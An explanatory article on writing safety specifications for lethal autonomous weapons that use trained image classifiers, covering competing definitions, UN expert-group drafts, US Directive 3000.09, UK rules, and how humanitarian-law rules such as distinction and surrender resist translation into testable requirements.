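# Safety specifications for lethal autonomous weapons with learned components

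## What a safety specification is, and what a learned component changes

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. An engagement is one application of force by the system to one target. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades, as have landmines, on some definitions. Some newer weapons, however, recognise their targets with a learned component, which is a part, typically an image classifier, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

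A safety specification is the full set of requirements that a lethal autonomous weapon, its use and its oversight must meet before anyone accepts its risk. With most machines, engineers write down what the machine should do and then check that it does. Most of the difficulty with these weapons arises because nobody can write down what a learned image classifier should do with every image it might receive.

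### What counts as a LAWS

The US Congressional Research Service (2025) found no universally accepted definition of lethal autonomous weapons. A year later, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reported that there was still no agreement on the term.

The closest thing to a common text is from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), where states discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its September 2026 report, which the lawyer Aurel Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes such a weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, and to cause loss of life when it does so. States have not yet decided whether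 the instrument they are drafting will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair interpreted this wording as applying to systems based on what they can do, not what their designers intended. Under the chair's interpretation, whether a weapon is covered also depends on how people describe the targets. If personnel pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have determined the targets themselves. If they give the weapon a class of targets and it works out which objects to attack, the weapon falls within the characterization.

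*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention after a person has activated it. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape or the infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The definition does not require the weapon to kill anyone or to use AI. The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 has a similar definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action from an operator. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person.

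Only the UN text has "identify" as a separate verb. The experts dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it that December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argues for removing it because people do part of the identifying for every such weapon when they choose the criteria, build the profile and set how close a match must be. If identification is treated as a separate function, a token human contribution to it could take a weapon outside the definition.

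Mines are an awkward case for these definitions. Once a mine is laid, a footstep sets it off with no further human act, which is all the ICRC requires, and the ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The American wording would also cover mines, but the directive excludes them. Under the UN wording, a mine's status depends on whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft of that wording, left room to exclude certain types of system later.

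A ship's close-in defence gun, which tracks incoming missiles and fires on them, fits the ICRC and US definitions when it runs in automatic mode. A sailor usually watches and can stop it, but does not choose its targets. On the chair's reading, the UN phrase about loss of life probably does not exclude the gun. The gun is there to destroy missiles, but purpose is irrelevant on that reading, and a gun that can hit a missile can presumably hit a crewed aircraft.

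Whether a loitering munition, which circles over an area before it strikes, meets the three definitions depends on how its target is selected. If an operator picks out one vehicle and the munition only locks on to it, none of the definitions applies. The Israeli-made Harpy meets all three. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. As Sari describes it, the weapon searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent.

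A targeting aid that only advises is not a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), gives the example of a vision system that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. The same software becomes part of a LAWS if it is connected directly to a weapon. Aids that only advise can still contribute to civilian deaths, but that is a problem of oversight.

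The phrase "operating together" makes that boundary harder to find. Earlier UN drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for example, a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery able to fire without it. Sari worries about a network in which one sensor finds a candidate target, another confirms it and a third node attacks, with the roles changing as circumstances change. It may not be possible to know in advance which combination is the weapon. Lawyers may be able to accept that uncertainty, but engineers must state what is in a system before they can state requirements on it. A safety specification therefore has to define the system's boundary itself, whatever the treaty text ends up covering.

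### What is in use, and how much of it is trained

Autonomy and AI are separate properties, though people often confuse them. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) observe that an anti-personnel mine works automatically without AI, while a robot might use a learned obstacle detector only to plan its path. They would prefer regulators to assess particular functions rather than treat autonomous weapons as a class. This approach suits a safety specification because each requirement has to apply to some function.

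According to the ICRC, militaries typically use the autonomous weapons now in service against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, adds that the older defensive systems have simple, fixed target profiles, roughly "a projectile in the sky", so an operator can understand what might trigger them. It contrasts them with newer designs that use AI, recognise more complex targets, are more mobile and cooperate in swarms.

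Some of these weapons already use trained recognition. Harpy looks up signatures in a library, but Rafael's SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, has a mode that matches what its seeker sees against learned representations of target types. This mode therefore identifies targets by features that correlate with them, in place of the features that matter in law. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) recounts an attack near Bakhmut, Ukraine, two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. It also attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to machines of this kind. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets at Bakhmut, and he said of the area that users choose, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." This is one manufacturer's account of his own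 product, and the only limit it mentions is the area.

### Writing a requirement and checking it

Safety engineers start from hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm. A weapon is meant to cause harm, so the hazard is force applied to the wrong person or object, in the wrong place or at the wrong time. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out the usual order of work. Engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, devise a safeguard, write it as a requirement with a test, build the system, check it, and monitor it in service.

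One hazard of the naval gun is that it turns to follow a missile and fires into its own ship. The requirement might be that the gun shall not fire while its barrel points within a stated range of angles. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. Engineers can read the code that blocks firing, then point the gun at every bearing in the range and confirm that it does not fire. Validation means checking that the specification requires the right thing, which here includes checking that the range covers the mast and the deck where people work. If the specified angles are wrong, the gun can pass verification and still hit the mast.

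(Lawyers also speak of "verification", meaning the duty to check that a particular object is a lawful target. Here the word has the engineers' sense unless "target" stands in front of it.)

### What training does to the specification

All of that depends on having a written specification. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a study for the US Navy, describes two ways to write one for ordinary software. Engineers can state the correct output for each input, or the rules the program must follow when it computes. They can then check the finished program against either kind of specification.

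A classifier comes about differently. Engineers collect *n* images, and people label each one, say as "armoured vehicle" or "other". An optimisation procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, θ, to make its answers disagree with the labels as little as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its label, *f* the classifier's answer and ℓ the penalty for a wrong one. This formula, together with the data, is the closest thing the classifier has to a specification. Only the labels indicate what an armoured vehicle is, and the formula doesn't cover images other than the *n* in the data. Kroll and Berzins call such a specification inductively defined, and ask what anyone can verify or validate against without an explicit one.

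Training also averages error across examples, so mistakes on rare cases have little effect on the overall score. Suppose one training image in a thousand shows an ambulance. A classifier that labels every ambulance an armoured vehicle loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, and training may well leave the fault in place. The National Academies report describes the general tendency of learning methods to achieve low overall error by doing worse on rare cases. It also describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of bears. A classifier with a fault of this kind can score very well on its training objective because the objective was a poor statement of what people wanted. This is a failure of validation, and reading the code would not reveal it.

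Engineers could write the specification for the gun's angles by hand. For the classifier, they would have to define, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a vehicle, and the National Academies report says it is not clear how anyone would do that. The alternative is to specify the classifier's behavior with data, but the report says such a specification "will always be incomplete", since nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. That assumption is less reliable under distribution shift, when the data the component receives in use differs from the data used to train or test it.

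Harpy's signature library may also be incomplete, but an engineer can check it entry by entry and notice that a radar is missing. This check isn't possible with a trained classifier because it has no entries.

A specification is still useful. Kroll and Berzins describe a partial remedy in which engineers put explicit bounds around the learned behaviour and argue that anything inside the bounds is safe, though they warn that such arguments rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. Engineers can also require an explicit maximum error rate, but a measured error rate depends on both the classifier and the test set, so the dispute becomes whether the test set resembles the battlefield.

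### A running example

One thing people want from a weapon is compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful and to spare civilians.

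*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, catalogues realistic situations in which states might use a LAWS. A much simpler case is enough to show where a specification becomes difficult to apply. Commanders authorise a system to attack certain types of armoured vehicle inside a marked zone for a set period. A trained image classifier scores each object the system's camera detects. If the score passes a threshold that people set beforehand, the system may engage without a human approving the individual strike. This system is a LAWS on the UN chair's reading because the commanders have named a class of targets rather than a particular formation.

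The weapon could attack outside the zone or after the period ends. If the position reading is right, ordinary code can guard against this by comparing a position and a clock with fixed values, and engineers can check that code much as they checked the gun. The weapon could also attack a lorry that the classifier scores as an armoured vehicle, and preventing that depends on how well the classifier was trained. Or it could correctly recognise an armoured vehicle and attack it while a bus full of people is beside it. The classifier has made no mistake, because nobody trained it to weigh the bus against the vehicle, but the strike may still be unlawful, and recognising vehicles more accurately would not prevent it.

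A specification for this system would need at least the parts below. Most have some counterpart in the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft, although the draft gives no figure for an acceptable error rate and does not mention a safety case.

1. Legal requirements, which restate distinction, proportionality and precautions as conditions that somebody can check, and a legal review of whether the weapon could be used lawfully.
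2. Operating limits on target types, area, duration, number of engagements and conditions of use.
3. Requirements on the classifier itself, covering its data, its errors, its response to unfamiliar objects and any learning after activation.
4. Tests, including realistic simulations, with the passing result fixed in advance.
5. An engagement protocol, meaning the ordered steps, checks and permissions between activation and the end of an attack, with a run-time monitor (a separate, simpler part that checks the system as it operates and can stop it).
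6. Human oversight: who may activate the system, what they must understand about it, and how and when they can intervene.
7. A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for this stated use.

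## What existing rules already require

Governments have already written parts of such a specification in UN drafts and national military policy. Diplomats and lawyers negotiated most of the wording, so it makes sense to check whether an engineer could test each clause. A clause is testable if two teams that ran the same trial on the same weapon would agree on whether the weapon passed. Many clauses are untestable only because they lack a number, which somebody could supply, but a few would remain untestable even with one.

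### The UN draft of December 2025

The most detailed list is in the "rolling text", a working draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS). The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced it in 2024 and kept revising it. The version of 18 December 2025 is not binding, and its opening lines make every agreement in it provisional.

The draft asks states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. For the weapon that hunts armoured vehicles inside a marked zone, testers can try to push the system past its limits on area, time and number of engagements and see whether it stops. The draft leaves the values blank, which is reasonable because they depend on the mission. Unlike the other limits, the limit on target types works only as well as the classifier does, and the weapon would record a misclassified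 lorry as a permitted target.

States should also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Engineers can test the first requirement by sending a stop order and timing the response, once someone sets a limit, such as two seconds or two minutes. The "and/or" is a bigger problem because, on a plain reading, a weapon that nobody can deactivate still complies if it destroys itself after an hour, and it could attack many targets in that time.

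Another clause bars the system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". If the parameters are stored in a file, engineers can compare the file before and after a mission. They can do the same with the classifier's internal numbers if training stopped before launch. A weapon that keeps learning in flight is harder to judge, because the set of objects that score above the threshold shifts while the written target type stays "armoured vehicle". The drafters presumably meant to cover this, since they mention machine learning, but "significantly" leaves open how far the scores may move. An engineer would have to invent a rule, such as requiring the updated classifier to give the same answers as the approved one on a fixed set of images, though it would be simpler to forbid updates during a mission.

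The main technical prohibition is on using weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Engineers know how to check physical limits such as range, endurance and blast radius. Anticipation could be tested too. Before a trial, the commander's staff would write down how many objects they expect the weapon to attack and of what kinds, and someone would then count what it attacked. But the draft doesn't specify how accurate the forecast must be, and the answer depends on who else is in the zone, which is a legal matter.

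Several clauses call for effort without requiring a particular result. States should reduce unintended bias and automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine's output) "as much as possible". They should also conduct testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations, so that people understand what the weapon can and cannot do, but the weapon does not have to pass. If the simulations showed the system attacking every bus, a state could field it and still meet the testing clause, though it would surely break the prohibitions elsewhere in the draft.

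A further clause calls for a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked in March 2026 that "significant" be removed because it invites permissive readings. The word is also hard to apply to a learned component. Retraining a classifier on a thousand new images is a modification, and nobody can tell how large its effect is without testing the classifier again. Read cautiously, the clause therefore requires at least a retest after every retraining.

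Auditors could check much of the rest from an organisation's paperwork, including whether it carried out a legal review, trained its operators and has a procedure for investigating incidents. The clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is harder to check because states disagree about what the phrase means.

### What the September 2026 report lost

Four technical terms (predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability) have not appeared consistently in these drafts. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January 2026 noticed that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was no longer in the text. Stop Killer Robots asked for all four terms in March, and they were in the text by the draft of 7 July. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted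 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph that applied all four to the weapon's operation and functioning, and a requirement that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately" predictable and reliable.

For an engineer these were the most useful words in the whole process, though they are not equally easy to test:

- Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should under stated conditions. Engineers have measured it for decades, and "adequately" only needs a figure.
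- Traceability means that records let investigators reconstruct an attack. A tester can pick an engagement at random and ask for the image, the score, the threshold and the software version.
- Predictability concerns whether people can foresee what the system will do, so the forecasting trial described above would serve.
- Explainability asks for an account of why the classifier scored an object as it did, in terms a person can follow. It has no agreed test, and a plausible explanation can be wrong about what the classifier actually relied on.

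The July draft had already dropped a clause from the December draft restricting the weapons to "military objects". The ICRC wanted it restored as a restriction to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Apart from the legal case for it, this limit suits image recognition, because a tank is recognisable whoever is using it, while a civilian bus that has carried soldiers looks the same when it returns to civilian use.

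The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records the chair explaining a revision he circulated on 3 September, with a day and a half left. He had removed a paragraph whose December version told states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" risked weakening duties states already have. He also replaced words like "substantially", which he called unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material", though it is hard to see how this helps an engineer.

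Another of his amendments changed the text to ensure that the matter "can be understood", because, he told delegates, understanding is difficult to ensure. Testing whether operators understand a weapon requires operators, questions and a pass mark, but a state could claim to satisfy "can be understood" by supplying a manual, even if nobody had read it.

The four technical terms survived that revision, with added clarification, although the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in humanitarian law. They did not survive the last night. The group stopped the clock on Friday 4 September and finished in the early hours of Saturday. The result is the document that UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version differs from the earlier text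 in these ways:

1. It no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.
2. It no longer refers to design and development.
3. It covers only international humanitarian law, where the draft had covered all international law.
4. It no longer refers to ethical considerations.

Human Rights Watch blames certain states, "including Russia and the United States", for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

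The deletions arguably left the legal duty intact, because existing law already prohibits weapons with unforeseeable effects, and nobody can anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unreliably. The ICRC itself had treated the deleted paragraph as a way of putting that prohibition into practice. The states that objected also had a point about "explainability", which engineers do not use in one settled sense either. That point is much weaker for "reliability", and deleting that word removed the obvious place for a future treaty to attach a figure, or at least a duty to set one.

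Removing "design and development" may be worse. The December draft would have required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account when designing and developing these weapons, as well as when using them. Whether a classifier confuses lorries with armoured vehicles depends mostly on what happens before any commander sees the weapon. A rule that covers only use leaves the commander to compensate for a fault that the engineers could have found.

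The chair told delegates that the surviving text still requires control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them, and that people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Another United Nations transcript shows that on the last afternoon Türkiye referred to paragraphs on legal reviews and mission parameters. Türkiye accepted these paragraphs, but it reads each "must" as restating whatever obligations a state already has, and it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires legal reviews. It also declared that nothing in the report obliges anyone to share source code or training data. If so, outsiders could verify very little about a learned component, even where the requirement is testable.

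### The November 2026 review conference

The report went to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, which had to decide what to do next. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

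Jurist reports that the expert group has a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, and its delegate had argued in September that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

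Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules. In August it had also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but the draft did not include one.

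The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, called the outcome a significant step forward. He told AFP, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the work ahead should settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. Løvold, by contrast, thinks Russia and the United States got the non-committal process they wanted, with a veto over any binding rule at the end of it. They do have that veto, because the convention works by consensus. No international text will include a tested error rate until at least 2028, and adding one will then require the agreement of the two governments that Human Rights Watch named when "reliability" was removed. Until then, humanitarian law still binds states, but the detailed requirements have to come from national rules.

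### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rule is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that its guidelines aimed "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive lists possible causes of these failures, including human error, faulty code, enemy cyber attacks, and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The last of these is close to what engineers now call distribution shift.

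The Pentagon rewrote the directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, in January 2023. The new version added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but the trade publication Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Both versions require rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing. The 2012 version said these measures were to "ensure" that a weapon functions as anticipated, but the 2023 version says they are to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does, a change that is relevant to learned components.

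The directive's standard of sufficient confidence is weaker than a guarantee, but testing can't support a guarantee because nobody can test a classifier on every possible image. To be testable, the standard needs two numbers, the failure rate that the weapon must stay below and how confident the tests must make us that it does. For example, a test programme could support or fail to support the claim that "we are 95 per cent confident that fewer than one engagement in a hundred hits the wrong object". The directive gives neither number, so the officials who approve a weapon decide what is sufficient, and they could decide differently for the next one.

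The confidence has to cover several requirements, and an engineer could test some much better than others. The weapon must complete engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's and operators' intentions or, if it can't, break off or seek further input from an operator. Once the commander's intentions are in the machine as numbers, a tester can check this in much the same way as the UN limits. The weapon must also function as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries". A test team can play an adversary, but a real one will adapt after the tests are over. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise failures, but the directive again states no pass mark. The best-known phrase in the directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is the least testable, because the directive doesn't define "appropriate".

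The most useful rule for trained systems in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 gets less attention than the rest of the directive. The Congressional Research Service explains that if a system's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning, the system must go through testing and evaluation again to show that it has kept its safety features. That account does not limit retesting to significant changes. Read strictly, the rule makes it nearly impossible to field a weapon that learns during a mission, since each update would require retesting.

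Senior officials must also approve covered weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. An auditor could confirm that the officials signed, but the signatures don't show how large a risk they accepted.

These requirements may soon change, if they haven't already. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and Tan reports that it gave the Pentagon 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with concerns about a rapid rewrite. He asked what would offset the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Shorter testing would matter most for learned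 components, because testing is almost the only basis for "sufficient confidence" in a classifier.

Suppliers' conditions on the use of their models may also become less effective. The Arms Control Association reports that a 2026 Pentagon order called for vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March, the department took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

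### The Senate text and the British rules

Congress may put some of this into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements meant to make it more specific. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a weapon would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. It would also have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of "target selection data and logic".

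These are closer to engineering requirements than anything in the UN report. A tester can try the manual control, cut a communications link to see what the fail-safe does, and pull the records after a trial. The demand for records amounts to traceability, a term that states had removed from the UN text by September. Traceability is only partly achievable for a learned component. The data are easy to keep, but the "logic" of a classifier is a very large set of numbers, and an investigator could not learn from an exact copy of them why the classifier mistook an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

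The committee would also write the directive's review process into law. It would make the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, responsible for showing that weapons work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. A new repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses is a good idea because they are far more common than disasters and show which kinds of object a classifier confuses. Even so, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

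The provisions in the draft the committee approved will bind the Pentagon only if the full Senate passes them, they survive negotiation with the House of Representatives, and the president signs them into law. It is uncertain how many will get that far.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, including logistics tools as well as weapons. It directs project teams to apply five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks over the life of a system. An auditor can check that the officer has been appointed and the assessment carried out. Unlike the UN report, JSP 936 names reliability explicitly, but each project has to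 set a reliability figure for its own system.

None of the clauses above sets a maximum rate for attacks on the wrong person or object. The table sorts the main clauses by whether a test could determine compliance.

| Document | Standing | Testable once somebody supplies a value | Needs a legal or policy judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rolling text, December 2025 | Non-binding draft | Area, duration and number of engagements; time to deactivate; changes to mission parameters | Effects that people can anticipate and limit; human judgement and control; bias reduction "as much as possible" |
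| UN draft, July 2026 | Superseded | Reliability; traceability; predictability, by comparing forecasts with trials | Explainability; human judgement and control |
| UN final report, September 2026 | Non-binding, adopted by consensus | Changes to mission parameters | Use and effects that people "can" understand; control and human judgement |
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Pentagon policy; president ordered an update in June 2026 | Time and area of engagements; retesting after changes | "Sufficient confidence"; "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
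| US Senate committee text, June 2026 | Draft bill | Means to intervene; manual fail-safe; monitoring data; target-selection records | "Ultimate human responsibility"; compliance with the law of war |
| JSP 936, November 2024 | UK defence policy | Reliability, with a figure for each project | Human-centricity; responsibility; understanding; bias and harm mitigation |

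## Turning the laws of war into requirements

The UN draft and the Pentagon directive both rely on humanitarian law where they give no figure, so writing that law as a list of conditions would fill many of their gaps. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) raised with the Human Rights Council the question of how far people could program autonomous weapons to comply with that law.

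One way to turn the laws of war into requirements is to work through invented battle scenarios. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) suggests that planners start from an intended use, ask what the law would require in that situation, and work back to technical requirements such as sensing accuracy or how precisely the weapon stays within a boundary. It contains 43 scenarios, each with a list of legal questions. It doesn't give answers because UNIDIR wants states to work those out for themselves, as the institute's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) makes clear.

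The scenario closest to the weapon that hunts armoured vehicles in a marked zone involves a supply convoy nearing a canal bridge. The convoy has armoured escorts and military-type cargo trucks. One vehicle may be carrying munitions, but nobody is sure which. Civilian cars share the road, the light is poor, and cloud will soon make the sensors less effective. If the attackers wait, the convoy will disperse into a more populated area. The first legal question on the list is what people have configured the weapon to treat as a target. It could be the convoy, the military equipment, the armoured vehicles or even the road.

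### Distinction: tanks, trucks and buses

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A tank contributes to military action by its nature because it is built for fighting. Most other objects qualify as military objectives only temporarily. The ICRC's examples are a hill (location), a hotel where troops are staying (use) and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross (purpose, meaning intended future use).

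The requirement "the system shall engage only military objectives" states the right rule, but compliance cannot be checked with a camera. "The system shall engage only objects that the classifier scores above 0.95 as a tank" is easy to check, but it is a different rule. Substituting it for the first rule requires someone to judge that anything in the zone that looks like a tank will be a military objective for as long as the weapon is active. That judgement is usually safe for tanks, but it can be wrong, for example if the crew has abandoned the tank and destroying it would bring no military advantage.

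"Armoured vehicle", the target type in the running example, is riskier than "tank" because it includes armoured personnel carriers. The ICRC lists these among the typical objectives by nature, but some armies use the same hulls as ambulances, which the law protects. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether designers have trained the system on locally relevant emblems, such as the red crescent as well as the red cross. Even a well-trained system can't recognise an emblem if the viewing angle hides it. It would be simpler to limit the target list to types that nobody in the area uses as ambulances, and accept that some lawful targets will escape.

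The specification should exclude buses from the weapon's permitted targets. Under Additional Protocol I, objects normally used by civilians are presumed civilian when there is doubt, and with a bus there will nearly always be doubt. A bus that carried troops an hour ago was a military objective then but probably isn't one now, and its appearance won't settle the matter. Engineers could try a tracking rule that lets the weapon attack a bus only if its sensors detected soldiers boarding and have not lost sight of the bus since. Testers could stage that situation, but the weapon would also have to recognise soldiers, detect when they got off and determine whether civilians were on board too. In the convoy scenario, the sensors also keep losing contact with the vehicles.

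The same reasoning applies to the convoy. The armoured escorts can go on the target list if none of them is an ambulance. The cargo trucks are doubtful, because in one version of the scenario they resemble commercial freight vehicles, and the ICRC warns that a weapon set to strike trucks that soldiers have taken over could strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The suspected munitions vehicle has to come off the list, even though it may be the most valuable vehicle in the convoy and a pilot with good intelligence might lawfully attack it. Restricting autonomous weapons to objectives by nature therefore has a real military disadvantage, which supporters of the restriction should admit.

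### People as targets

Soldiers are lawful targets until they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning that they have surrendered or that wounds or sickness have left them defenceless. A specification can state that "the system shall not engage a surrendering soldier", but there is no agreed list of the ways soldiers surrender. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A soldier's legal status can also change in seconds, and one putting down a rifle to raise his hands can look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoulder it.

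The protection of civilians is no easier to turn into a requirement. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether an act counts as direct participation can depend on its purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he means to sell them for his own gain but is a lawful target if he is taking them to help the enemy, although both thefts would look the same on camera.

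Keeping the weapon away from civilians solves only part of the problem. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe another scenario in which an armoured brigade attacks trenches and bunkers in the mountains, hours from the nearest settlement. Fog cuts visibility to a few hundred metres, and in one variant there is a small medical post with wounded men among the defenders. Their question is how the attacker would respect the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that using weapons that target people but cannot recognise surrender may breach this ban, especially in swarms.

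Much of this reasoning is about weapons that match a sensor reading to a fixed profile. The ICRC also says that only humans can reliably judge the context of a surrender, but this is a prediction about technology and may prove wrong. A model that interprets whole scenes might recognise many surrenders that a heat-signature matcher would miss. But then a learned component would be making the legal judgement, and testers would have no agreed right answers to check it against. Soldiers' judgements can't be checked that way either, though a court can at least ask a soldier what he saw and why he fired.

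### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC's central argument applies to autonomous weapons of every kind, with or without AI. It goes roughly like this:

1. Each time the weapon selects and strikes something, that is an attack, and every attack must comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. Humans must judge whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot delegate that judgement to a machine.
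3. After activation, the weapon selects and strikes without human intervention, so people have to make the judgement at activation.
4. At activation, the user does not know what will trigger a strike, or exactly where or when.
5. The user must therefore judge in advance every strike the system might make, across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.
6. People can do this only if the possible outcomes are few.
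7. Lawful use therefore requires strict limits on targets, area, duration, number of strikes and the situation of use.

The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins, and whether a mission with many strikes is one attack or several. This matters for proportionality because, if the whole mission were one attack, the military advantage from nine successful strikes might excuse a tenth that killed a family. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as several loitering weapons hitting radars to break an air-defence system, but says that an attack must have defined limits. If a weapon hit unrelated tanks over an afternoon, its users would have to justify each strike separately.

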